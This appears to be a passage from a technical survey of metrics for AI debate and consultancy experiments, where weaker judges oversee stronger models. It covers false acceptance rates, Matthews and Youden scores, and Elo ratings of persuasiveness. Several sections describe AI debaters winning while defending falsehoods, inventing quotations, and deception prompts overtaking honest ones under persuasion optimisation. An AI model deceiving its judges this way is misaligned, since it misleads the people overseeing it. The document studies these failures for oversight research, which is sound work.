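An open debate still has a true side and a false side, because the opponent has to defend whichever answer the protagonist rejected. The dishonest win rate is therefore still 1 minus accuracy, but it now combines two very different events. The judge may accept the protagonist's wrong answer, or the opponent may persuade the judge to reject a right one. In open consultancy, the dishonest win rate no longer equals 1 minus accuracy, because nobody defends a falsehood when the consultant is right. The false side can win only on the questions that the consultant gets wrong.

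Kenton and colleagues found that judges sided with the AI's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. This made judges slightly more accurate in consultancy when the choice was right, but they were much more accurate in debate when it was wrong, because an equally capable opponent argued for the right answer.

Overall accuracy mostly did not reflect this advantage. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in consultancy. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have preferred consultancy, even though judges seldom noticed the AI's mistakes under that protocol.

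Because most of the AI's choices were right, a small loss of accuracy on those can cancel out a much larger gain on the wrong ones. If 88% are right, a drop of one percentage point in the judge's accuracy on the right answers cancels out a gain of 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3 points, on the wrong ones. At 71%, it cancels out about 2.4 points. As the AI gets more answers right, overall accuracy depends less on whether the judge can catch the remaining errors.

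Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers in open roles, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, than when the experimenter assigned the answer. They accepted right answers about equally often in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, a dishonest win rate from assigned roles will tend to understate how often a judge would accept an AI's real mistakes.

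### False acceptance and false rejection

Many newer experiments have no pair of competing answers. A proposer gives one answer, a critic may attack it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. The judge can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

false acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false rejection rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

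Here is how two protocols might compare on 1,000 proposed answers, of which 880 are right:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 792 | 836 |
| Right answers rejected | 88 | 44 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 30 |
| Judge accuracy | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 75% |

Protocol B has higher accuracy than Protocol A because its judge accepts 44 more right answers, but the judge also accepts 30 more wrong ones, an increase of 50%. A person who used only the accepted answers would be worse off under Protocol B, where 9.7% of them would be wrong, compared with 7.0% under Protocol A.

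The same thing happened in one experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for visual puzzles. When the judge could also read Opus 4.6's defence of its solution, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.7%, but wrongly accepted solutions also rose, from 16.0% to 27.7% of all verdicts. About 39.5% of the solutions were wrong, so the false acceptance rate rose from roughly 41% to 70%. Accuracy improved only because the judge went from rejecting about a third of the right solutions to rejecting very few.

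Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the more serious error when verdicts are used as training rewards. Accepting a bad answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. The difference is smaller in training methods that score answers relative to one another, because a good answer that goes unrewarded then becomes less likely in future. But for a person deciding whether to run a piece of code, the two errors clearly have different consequences, and accuracy weights them equally.

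### Combining the two errors

The false acceptance rate isn't enough by itself either, because a judge who rejects everything has a rate of zero. Researchers often use a single score that accounts for both kinds of error. The formulas use TP for the number of right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected.

Written with these counts, macro-F1 is:

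macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track the judge's performance while they trained debaters. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, and it falls when a model misleads the judge into either accepting bad answers or rejecting good ones.

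For Protocol A, the numerator is 792 × 60 − 60 × 88 = 42,240 and the denominator is about 115,400, which gives a coefficient of 0.37. Protocol B's coefficient is 0.25. Macro-F1 is also higher for Protocol A, at 0.68 versus 0.62. Both metrics reverse the accuracy ranking because they give more weight than accuracy does to performance on the wrong answers, which are the smaller group.

The earlier objection to macro-F1 was that it gives different scores to two judges who are both guessing. A judge who accepts half of the answers at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. With 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, the first judge will, on average, accept 250 of each kind and reject 250 of each. The second will accept 450 of each and reject 50, so the F1 score is 900 / 1,400, or 0.64, for right answers and 100 / 600, or 0.17, for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average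 of the two.

The Matthews coefficient does not have this flaw. Its numerator is 250 × 250 − 250 × 250 = 0 for the first judge and 450 × 50 − 450 × 50 = 0 for the second. The numerator is zero at any acceptance rate, because a judge who guesses accepts the same proportion of right and wrong answers, which makes the two products equal.

However, the Matthews coefficient changes with the proportion of right answers. The judge in Protocol A accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With 880 right answers in 1,000, the coefficient is 0.37, but with 500 it would be 0.44, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This could matter during training, when the proportion of right answers changes as the proposer improves.

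*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate language-model judges, recommends a simpler measure called Youden's J:

Youden's J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Youden's J is 0.40 for Protocol A and 0.20 for Protocol B. These values don't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, as long as the judge's rates of accepting each stay the same. J is zero for any judge who guesses. In random consultancy, accuracy equals 50% plus half of J.

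### Adding a critic to code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure. The proposer solved one of 976 competitive-programming problems or one of 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids of coloured squares. A program was correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle solution was correct if it matched a hidden grid exactly.

A critic, another copy of the proposer's model, read the solution and said whether it agreed. The two then argued their positions before a weaker judge, which decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. Neither AI was told to defend a falsehood, so the wrong solutions were the model's own mistakes.

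The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge. The last two columns of the table show the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong and accepted, consultancy | Wrong and accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
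| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges: their false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while their false rejections changed little. It made no detectable difference to the other two.

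Those reductions are larger than they look because they are shares of all verdicts, including verdicts on correct solutions. Among wrong solutions only, a critic's help reduced false acceptance from about 61% to 33% for the first pair, from 49% to 22% for the second, and from 70% to 47% for the third, in which Opus was the judge.

The objection about guessing is valid for macro-F1 in general, but it does not overturn the result for the first pair. About 74% of the solutions were right, and the judge accepted roughly 86% of all solutions in consultancy and 79% in debate. Judges who guessed at those two rates would score about 0.49 and 0.50, so accepting fewer solutions explains about one point of the 14-point improvement in macro-F1. The Matthews coefficient also rises, from about 0.44 to 0.67.

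The wording of the judge's instructions had a much larger effect. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and some related instructions for the first pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. When Qwen3.5-122B was both debater and judge, the advantage was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance. In both cases, the advantage shrank mainly because consultancy results improved.

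### When a critic helps

The researchers' explanation is that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, the condition mentioned earlier. In the first pair, the critic's decisions to agree or disagree had a macro-F1 of about 0.86. The judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.85 after reading the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, or slightly worse, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's arguments.

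The debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage was not enough for debate to succeed.

The judge also has to test what the critic says. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts and recorded whether judges had done any checking of their own. Among correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share in which the judge had done so was 82% in consultancy and 31% in debate. For the three judges that debate helped, the share was at least 88% in both protocols. No person spot-checked these reviews, but the reviewer's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 51 points.

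In one programming problem, for example, the gpt-oss proposer's code failed when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge replied with a table of test results that included a special rule for zero that the code did not contain, and accepted the code with a stated confidence of 0.99. By contrast, when a critic said that a program for building trees accepted impossible requests, Qwen3.5-35B, acting as judge, made up a small request, traced the program's steps and found that the resulting tree did not match it.

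Five pairs are too few to establish the explanation. The critic's lack of an advantage and the judge's failure to check occurred in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. The three successful pairs also included the most capable models, and something else about those models may explain their success.

The design also leaves out the hardest part of the original problem, which is a proposer or critic that tries to deceive the judge. Its critic is free to agree and has no reason to mislead, so it is closer to a second opinion than to an opponent. The results show that a good second opinion helps a weak judge reject honest mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about deliberate deception.

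Compared with a judge who saw only the solution, debate reduced false acceptances for the first two pairs but not for the Opus pair. For that pair, accepted wrong solutions rose from 16.0% to 18.5% of all verdicts, and the false acceptance rate rose from about 41% to 47%. On its own, Opus 4.5 had rejected too many right solutions, and debate mainly persuaded it to accept more of them. Its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 80.7%, its macro-F1 from 0.62 to 0.77 and its Matthews coefficient from about 0.24 to 0.61. All three scores can improve while the judge accepts more wrong solutions, so experimenters who care about false acceptance have to report it separately.

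### Errors in the ground truth

Earlier in 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The debaters could take any position, so both could be wrong, and when they were, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument. In such cases the false side wins unless the judge rejects both debaters, so a high dishonest win rate may reflect how often neither debater knew the answer.

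But some of the answers counted as wrong were correct. On BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% in debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to faults in the tasks and their tests. An automated review later found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so its verdicts counted as errors.

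A few test errors can badly distort the false acceptance rate when most answers are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, but the test wrongly fails 50 of them. A perfect judge would accept all 900. The test would then count 150 answers as wrong, including 50 that the judge accepted. The judge's measured accuracy would still be 95%, but its measured false acceptance rate would be 33%.

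## Elo ratings of persuasiveness

Win rates depend on the opponent, so they cannot be used to directly compare two debaters that have never met. Arpad Elo devised a rating system that solved this problem for chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Khan and colleagues adapted the system to measure how often a debater persuades a judge.

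### From win rates to ratings

Suppose models X and Y debate 100 questions. X defends the correct answer every time and wins 75 debates. They then swap answers and debate the same questions again, and X wins 45. Its average win rate is 60%. Without the swap, X would have looked much stronger than it is, because the correct answer was easier to defend.

An experimenter can calculate this average without knowing which answers are correct, using only a record of which answer each debater defended and which answer the judge chose.

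The next step is to find ratings E1 and E2 that satisfy this equation:

average win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E2 − E1)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%. The constant 400 sets the scale: as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. For a single pair, the equation can be turned round:

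rating lead = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(win rate / loss rate)

X's lead over Y is therefore 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points. Only differences between ratings mean anything, so the experimenter sets one debater's rating to zero.

With three or more debaters, the results will usually conflict a little. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the Elo equation predicts that X will beat Z 69% of the time. If the real figure is 65%, no set of ratings fits all three results, and a computer has to search for the ratings that fit best. Khan and colleagues minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues chose the ratings that made the actual results most likely, because this worked better with few games.

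Kenton and colleagues also used 500 in place of 400 in the Elo formula. A lead of 100 points therefore means a 61% win rate in their study, but 64% in the study that used 400. Multiplying a difference on the 500 scale by 0.8 converts it to the usual 400 scale.

Chess federations update ratings after each game by adding K × (result − predicted win rate), where K sets the size of the adjustment, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. Suppose two players start at zero, K is 40, and each wins once. The player who wins first rises to 20 points, which gives it a 56% predicted chance of winning the second game. When it loses that game, it falls to about −2, and the other player ends at about +2. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by shuffling the results many times and rating each version. Fitting all the results at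 once, as both debate studies did, avoids the problem. Statisticians call the underlying formula the Bradley–Terry model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that researchers adopted it for language models because it gives old and new comparisons equal weight.

### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters chose the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts, while others revised a draft after another model criticised it.

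The experimenters held a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each round pairs players with similar records who have not yet met. Each debater played four matches, for 40 in total, compared with 190 if every debater had played every other. Each match covered 291 questions and produced two win rates, one for each assignment of the answers, so the ratings are based on 80 win rates. The usual rule for this format called for a fifth round, but the experimenters thought the ratings were already representative and skipped it to save the expense.

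The choice of language model affected the ratings most, and GPT-4-Turbo did best. Sampling more drafts also helped. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat the same model with one draft in 77% of debates, equivalent to a lead of about 214 Elo points. Khan and colleagues recalculated the ratings with another system, TrueSkill, and the ranking stayed the same.

### Separate ratings for truth and falsehood

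An overall rating averages a debater's performance on both sides. To find out whether the truth is easier to defend, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer and one for debates in which it defended the incorrect answer. In effect, each debater becomes two players:

win rate of debater 1 when defending the truth = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(incorrect rating of debater 2 − correct rating of debater 1)/400</sup>)

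The truth advantage is a debater's correct rating minus its incorrect rating.

Estimating an individual debater's truth advantage takes at least three debaters. In the example above, X won 75% of debates when it defended the truth, so its correct rating is 191 points above Y's incorrect rating. Y won 55% when it defended the truth, so its correct rating is 35 points above X's incorrect rating. These leads add up to 226 points, which is also the sum of the two debaters' truth advantages. The average advantage is therefore 113 points, but each debater's share of the total can't be calculated from these results. It could be if X and Y each also debated a third debater.

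The truth advantage also predicts judge accuracy in self-play. When a model debates its own copy, the honest copy has the model's correct rating and the dishonest copy has its incorrect rating. The judge is right whenever the honest copy wins. Writing A for the truth advantage and putting these two ratings into the formula gives:

predicted judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(incorrect rating − correct rating)/400</sup>) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−A/400</sup>)

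| Truth advantage | Predicted accuracy, usual scale (400) | Predicted accuracy, Kenton and colleagues' scale (500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 61% |
| 200 | 76% | 72% |
| 400 | 91% | 86% |

Predicted accuracy depends only on the difference between a debater's ratings on the two sides, so it would not change if the debater gained 300 points on both. The formula can also convert a judge's accuracy into a truth advantage. The 76% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judge corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and the 88% accuracy of their human judges to about 346.

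A truth advantage does not prove that the debate helped. If a judge ignored the debaters and was right 80% of the time from general knowledge, every debater would win 80% of debates when defending the truth and 20% when defending a falsehood, a truth advantage of 241 points. The truth advantage should therefore be compared with the same baselines as accuracy, starting with what the judge would have answered alone.

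### What the overall rating leaves out

Here are two imaginary debaters, each tested against opponents who have a rating of zero on both sides:

| | Persuader | Honest specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when defending the truth | 90% | 70% |
| Wins when defending a falsehood | 90% | 30% |
| Overall rating | 382 | 0 |
| Truth advantage | 0 | 294 |
| Predicted accuracy in self-play | 50% | 84% |

The persuader would rank first, but a judge watching two copies of it debate would do no better than chance. The specialist is only average at winning, yet the judge picks the true answer in 84% of its debates. If the persuader argued for the false answer against the specialist, it would win about 79% of the time.

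An overall rating thus compares how well debaters persuade a particular judge, without measuring whether the persuasion favours the truth. In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, debaters with higher overall ratings also had larger truth advantages. The formula does not require this pattern, and Kenton and colleagues found no such clear trend on their wider set of tasks, although all their debaters had a positive truth advantage.

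The overall rating is still useful for checking that debaters are trying to win. Khan and colleagues advise researchers to choose prompts by rating instead of by judge accuracy. When the dishonest side concedes, accuracy rises but the debater's overall rating falls, since half of that rating comes from defending wrong answers. One small edit to a consultant's prompt made the consultant concede on an extra 3% of questions. But choosing prompts by overall rating alone could produce the persuader in the table, so researchers need to look at the truth advantage as well.

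### Ratings depend on the judge

After the tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two more judges. In one match, GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts faced GPT-4-Turbo with 32. All three judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but by very different margins:

| Judge | Win rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo | Implied lead of GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 18.1% | 262 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 25.3% | 188 points |
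| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.4% | 144 points |

The arguments were identical, so the differences came entirely from the judges. Across the tournament, stronger judges produced a wider range of debater ratings. A narrow range can therefore mean either that the debaters are equally skilled or that the judge cannot tell them apart.

The ranking also changed with the judge. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues suggest that it placed highest with GPT-4-Turbo because that model had selected the drafts, so they suited its preferences best.

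A judge might also favour models from its own family. Kenton and colleagues' Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest, and they speculated that this bias was the reason. However, they rated debaters only with Gemini judges, so GPT-3.5 may just have been a poor debater. Khan and colleagues used judges from two families and saw no clear sign of favouritism. For example, Claude 2.1 ranked the 16-draft version of itself lower than GPT-4-Turbo did.

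The judges' preference for longer arguments also affects ratings. In a smaller tournament, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and longer arguments earned higher ratings.

Elo ratings from model judges may not measure persuasiveness to humans, who may rank debaters differently. Averaged over the three model judges, one version of Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60, a gap that predicts a 69% win rate for Claude. When people judged debates and consultancies by these two debaters, the results were very similar for both models. This evidence is indirect because the people never saw the two models debate each other.

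Elo ratings also depend on the questions and opponents. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports drastically different ratings for the same language model in programming contests, depending on the order of its submissions, the difficulty of the contests and chance. It advises comparing ratings only when the experimental settings are the same. By that standard, the ratings in the two debate studies are not comparable, even after converting the scale. The studies used different judges, questions and opponents, and Kenton and colleagues calculated their ratings from opening arguments only.

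### Cycles

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of debates, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts that every match will be even. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and the ratings don't show that the result depends on who debates whom.

Language-model judges do produce cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had models judge which of two responses better followed an instruction. The responses came from four groups of three models. Depending on the group, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on about 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. The judges' tendency to favour a response because of its position explained some but not all of these cycles.

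Averaging the results removed most of the cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models and saw each pair of responses in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, so a ranking based on results against one fixed opponent changed with the choice of opponent. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting Bradley–Terry ratings gave a ranking closer to that of human voters. These comparisons used single responses, and debaters who can answer each other may have more ways to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

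In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and human votes on chatbots. All eight departed from the model by more than chance would explain. Simple ratings still often predicted the next result better than systems that can represent cycles, such as those that give each player several numbers. These more complex systems need many games per player to estimate the extra numbers. They did better on the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered over 62,000 games between only 27 types of deck.

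Tang and colleagues also show that ratings can put players in the wrong order when some pairs meet much more often than others, as in Swiss tournaments, which match players of similar strength. In the tournament of 20 debaters, 150 of the 190 possible pairs never met, so most cycles would have gone unnoticed. There is no evidence that the ranking was wrong, but the design could have produced little such evidence. With only four or five debaters, researchers can have every pair meet and publish all the win rates next to the ratings.

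### Questions without a correct answer

Moral and other subjective questions have no ground truth with which to calculate accuracy or a truth advantage, so a debate on them can measure only persuasiveness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. This experiment preceded the one on unfamiliar scientific topics.

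The experimenters began with 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question several times, both in its original wording and rephrased. The experimenters treated a consistent answer as the model's belief and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. Every pair of models then debated each of these questions twice, swapping positions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

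When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o had −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. With only six pairs, it is easy to check how well these numbers reproduce the results:

| Match | Win rate predicted from the ratings | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 61% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 70% | 69% |
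| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 57% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 56% |

A single rating per debater was enough here because there were no cycles and the largest error was 4 percentage points. The ranking was less stable across formats. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved slightly ahead of GPT-4o when the debaters spoke in turn, which gave the second speaker an advantage.

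Carro and colleagues then split each model's rating in two, one for arguing for its own belief and one for arguing against it, much as others had done for correct and incorrect answers. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs. In the debates with alternating turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally persuasive when defending their own beliefs, but o3 had a much higher overall rating because Claude's rating dropped much more when it argued against its belief.

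Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could produce the same result. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same position (the minimum possible is 50%). Each model had defended both positions equally often, so the judge seems to have favoured one position on most questions regardless of which model defended it. Most models would probably give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if their arguments were no better.

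The debaters may also have written for the wrong audience. In the debates with alternating turns, their instructions described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a debater's belief, such as a vindictive person. Models often chose to defend the position this judge would like, but seldom abandoned their beliefs when the instructions did not describe the judge. The real judge had instructions to be objective, so arguments written for a vindictive person may have failed.

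A further test makes it less likely that better arguments explain the result. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief. GPT-5-chat generally rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one does not believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments. That could explain the higher quality, but not why those arguments lost more often. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for its own answers before the debates would have shown whether it already agreed with the winning side.

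## Judge accuracy as debaters grow stronger

A judge accuracy of 76% describes one judge and one set of debaters. It may be high only because today's language models are poor liars, and future debaters will probably argue better for both false and true answers. To anticipate this, researchers test debaters of different strengths and see whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as the debaters get more skilled.

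### Level and slope

The usual measure is the slope of judge accuracy plotted against debater skill. Accuracy comes from the debater's self-play debates, and skill is the debater's Elo rating or its win rate against other debaters.

slope = change in self-play accuracy / change in the debater's rating

Suppose four debaters have ratings of −100, 0, 100 and 200, and the judge's accuracy in their self-play debates is 68%, 70%, 75% and 77%. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3.2 percentage points for every 100 rating points.

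How judge accuracy changes as debaters grow stronger can matter more than how high it is now. Suppose one protocol has an accuracy of 85% but loses 2 percentage points for every 100-point gain in debater skill, while another has an accuracy of 76% and gains 1 percentage point. If both trends stay linear, the protocols will be tied at 79% once debaters have gained 300 skill points, and the second will be more accurate from then on.

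### Better models and more drafts

Khan and colleagues plotted judge accuracy against debater rating for the 20 debaters in their tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Higher ratings correlated strongly with more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, however, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive.

Part of the fall in consultancy is arithmetic. A consultant's win rate is the average of how often the judge believes it when it is right and when it is wrong. If the win rate is above 50%, it limits the judge's accuracy:

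highest possible accuracy = 150% − consultant's win rate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time and wins 90% of the time overall, it must win at least 80% of the time when it is wrong, even if it always wins when it is right. The judge's accuracy then cannot exceed 60%, however good the arguments are.

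At a win rate of 100%, accuracy has to be exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues added this point to the data when they fitted lines to the consultancy results. It is correct by definition but was not measured, and it pulls the far end of the line towards 50%. Debate has no equivalent limit, because every debater wins half of its self-play debates whatever the judge's accuracy. The falling line for consultancy shows a real danger, since these consultants became more persuasive largely by winning more false cases, but it is not directly comparable with the rising line for debate.

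How debaters quote may explain some of the rise in judge accuracy in debate. Stronger debaters invented quotations less often and used more and longer verified passages. Accurate quotation should help the honest side more, because the story supports its answer. If this explains the trend, the gains will stop once every debater quotes accurately. Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters.

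Kenton and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on their nine tasks, with only five debaters. These were four language models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro entered twice, once writing a single draft and once choosing the best of four. On tasks with a hidden source text, higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On text questions with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges relied less on the debaters when the judges could see the whole problem. Flat accuracy on such questions is weak evidence for or against debate, because the judge might have given much the same answers whoever was arguing.

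Choosing the best of four drafts (best-of-N sampling) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's debater rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. The experimenters called this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is a stand-in for training.

### Debaters trained to win

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other's argument. Training rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The debaters' ratings rose with training, and rose further when the debaters also chose from several drafts. But the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough for a strong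 relationship to appear.

The same update reports that accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over three stages of the judge's training, in which the judge learned from the correct answers. Each figure is an average over all the debaters, so the rise does not measure the effect of stronger debaters. A judge trained on the same questions without reading any debates stayed at about 67%. Kenton and colleagues later cited Radhakrishnan's update as having found a stronger effect of debater skill than they did, but the update does not support this.

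Arnesen and colleagues did find a rise in judge accuracy. Their debater, a small version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then wrote two versions of each speech, continued the debate from both, and learned to favour the version that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending. The researchers used a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo and trained on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

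Arnesen and colleagues tested the debater at several stages of training on 433 new questions. Its win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Under the Elo formula, the change in win rate equals a gain of about 262 Elo points, so accuracy rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points for every 100 Elo points. This slope is not directly comparable with those from other studies, because Arnesen and colleagues counted a win only after combining two debates in which the models had swapped sides.

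Consultants trained in a similar way raised their win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. This is a fairer test of consultancy than the earlier one, because it was mathematically possible for accuracy to improve considerably at these win rates.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried the fairer baseline described earlier, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer but the consultants never reply to each other. Averaged over all stages of training, judge accuracy was 77% in debate, 75% with this two-sided baseline and 68% with a single consultant. However, accuracy with the two-sided baseline did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

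The difference may come from what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant. Of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first. An opponent's well-supported case may make unsupported claims look worse, which would give a debater more reason to find evidence.

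### Evolved instructions

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved a language model's prompts and left the model itself unchanged. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One deception prompt was simply "You invent data". Over 20 generations, they tested the prompts against each other in debates about hidden stories, discarded the lower-rated half of almost every family, and had a language model write new variations on the rest.

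In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on separate test questions was 0.892, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope, so it can be strong even when accuracy improves very little.

The exception among the seven families, a control made up of "inept" prompts, also makes this correlation hard to interpret. The experimenters removed its best members instead of its worst. Suppose every competent prompt led to 75% accuracy, whatever its rating, and every inept one led to 55%. The overall correlation would be strongly positive, even though extra skill made no difference among competent prompts. Recalculating the correlation without the inept family would show whether this happened.

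In another run, with 100 questions, prompts based on rationality led for most generations, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deceptive strategies.

### A slope for any protocol

Elo ratings need opponents, so they can't measure the skill of a consultant who argues alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced both axes of the graph with measures that work for any protocol. The vertical axis shows the agent score difference, and the horizontal axis shows the expected agent score, which is the reward an AI can expect under the protocol:

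expected agent score = *q* × log *p*<sub>true</sub> + (1 − *q*) × log *p*<sub>false</sub>

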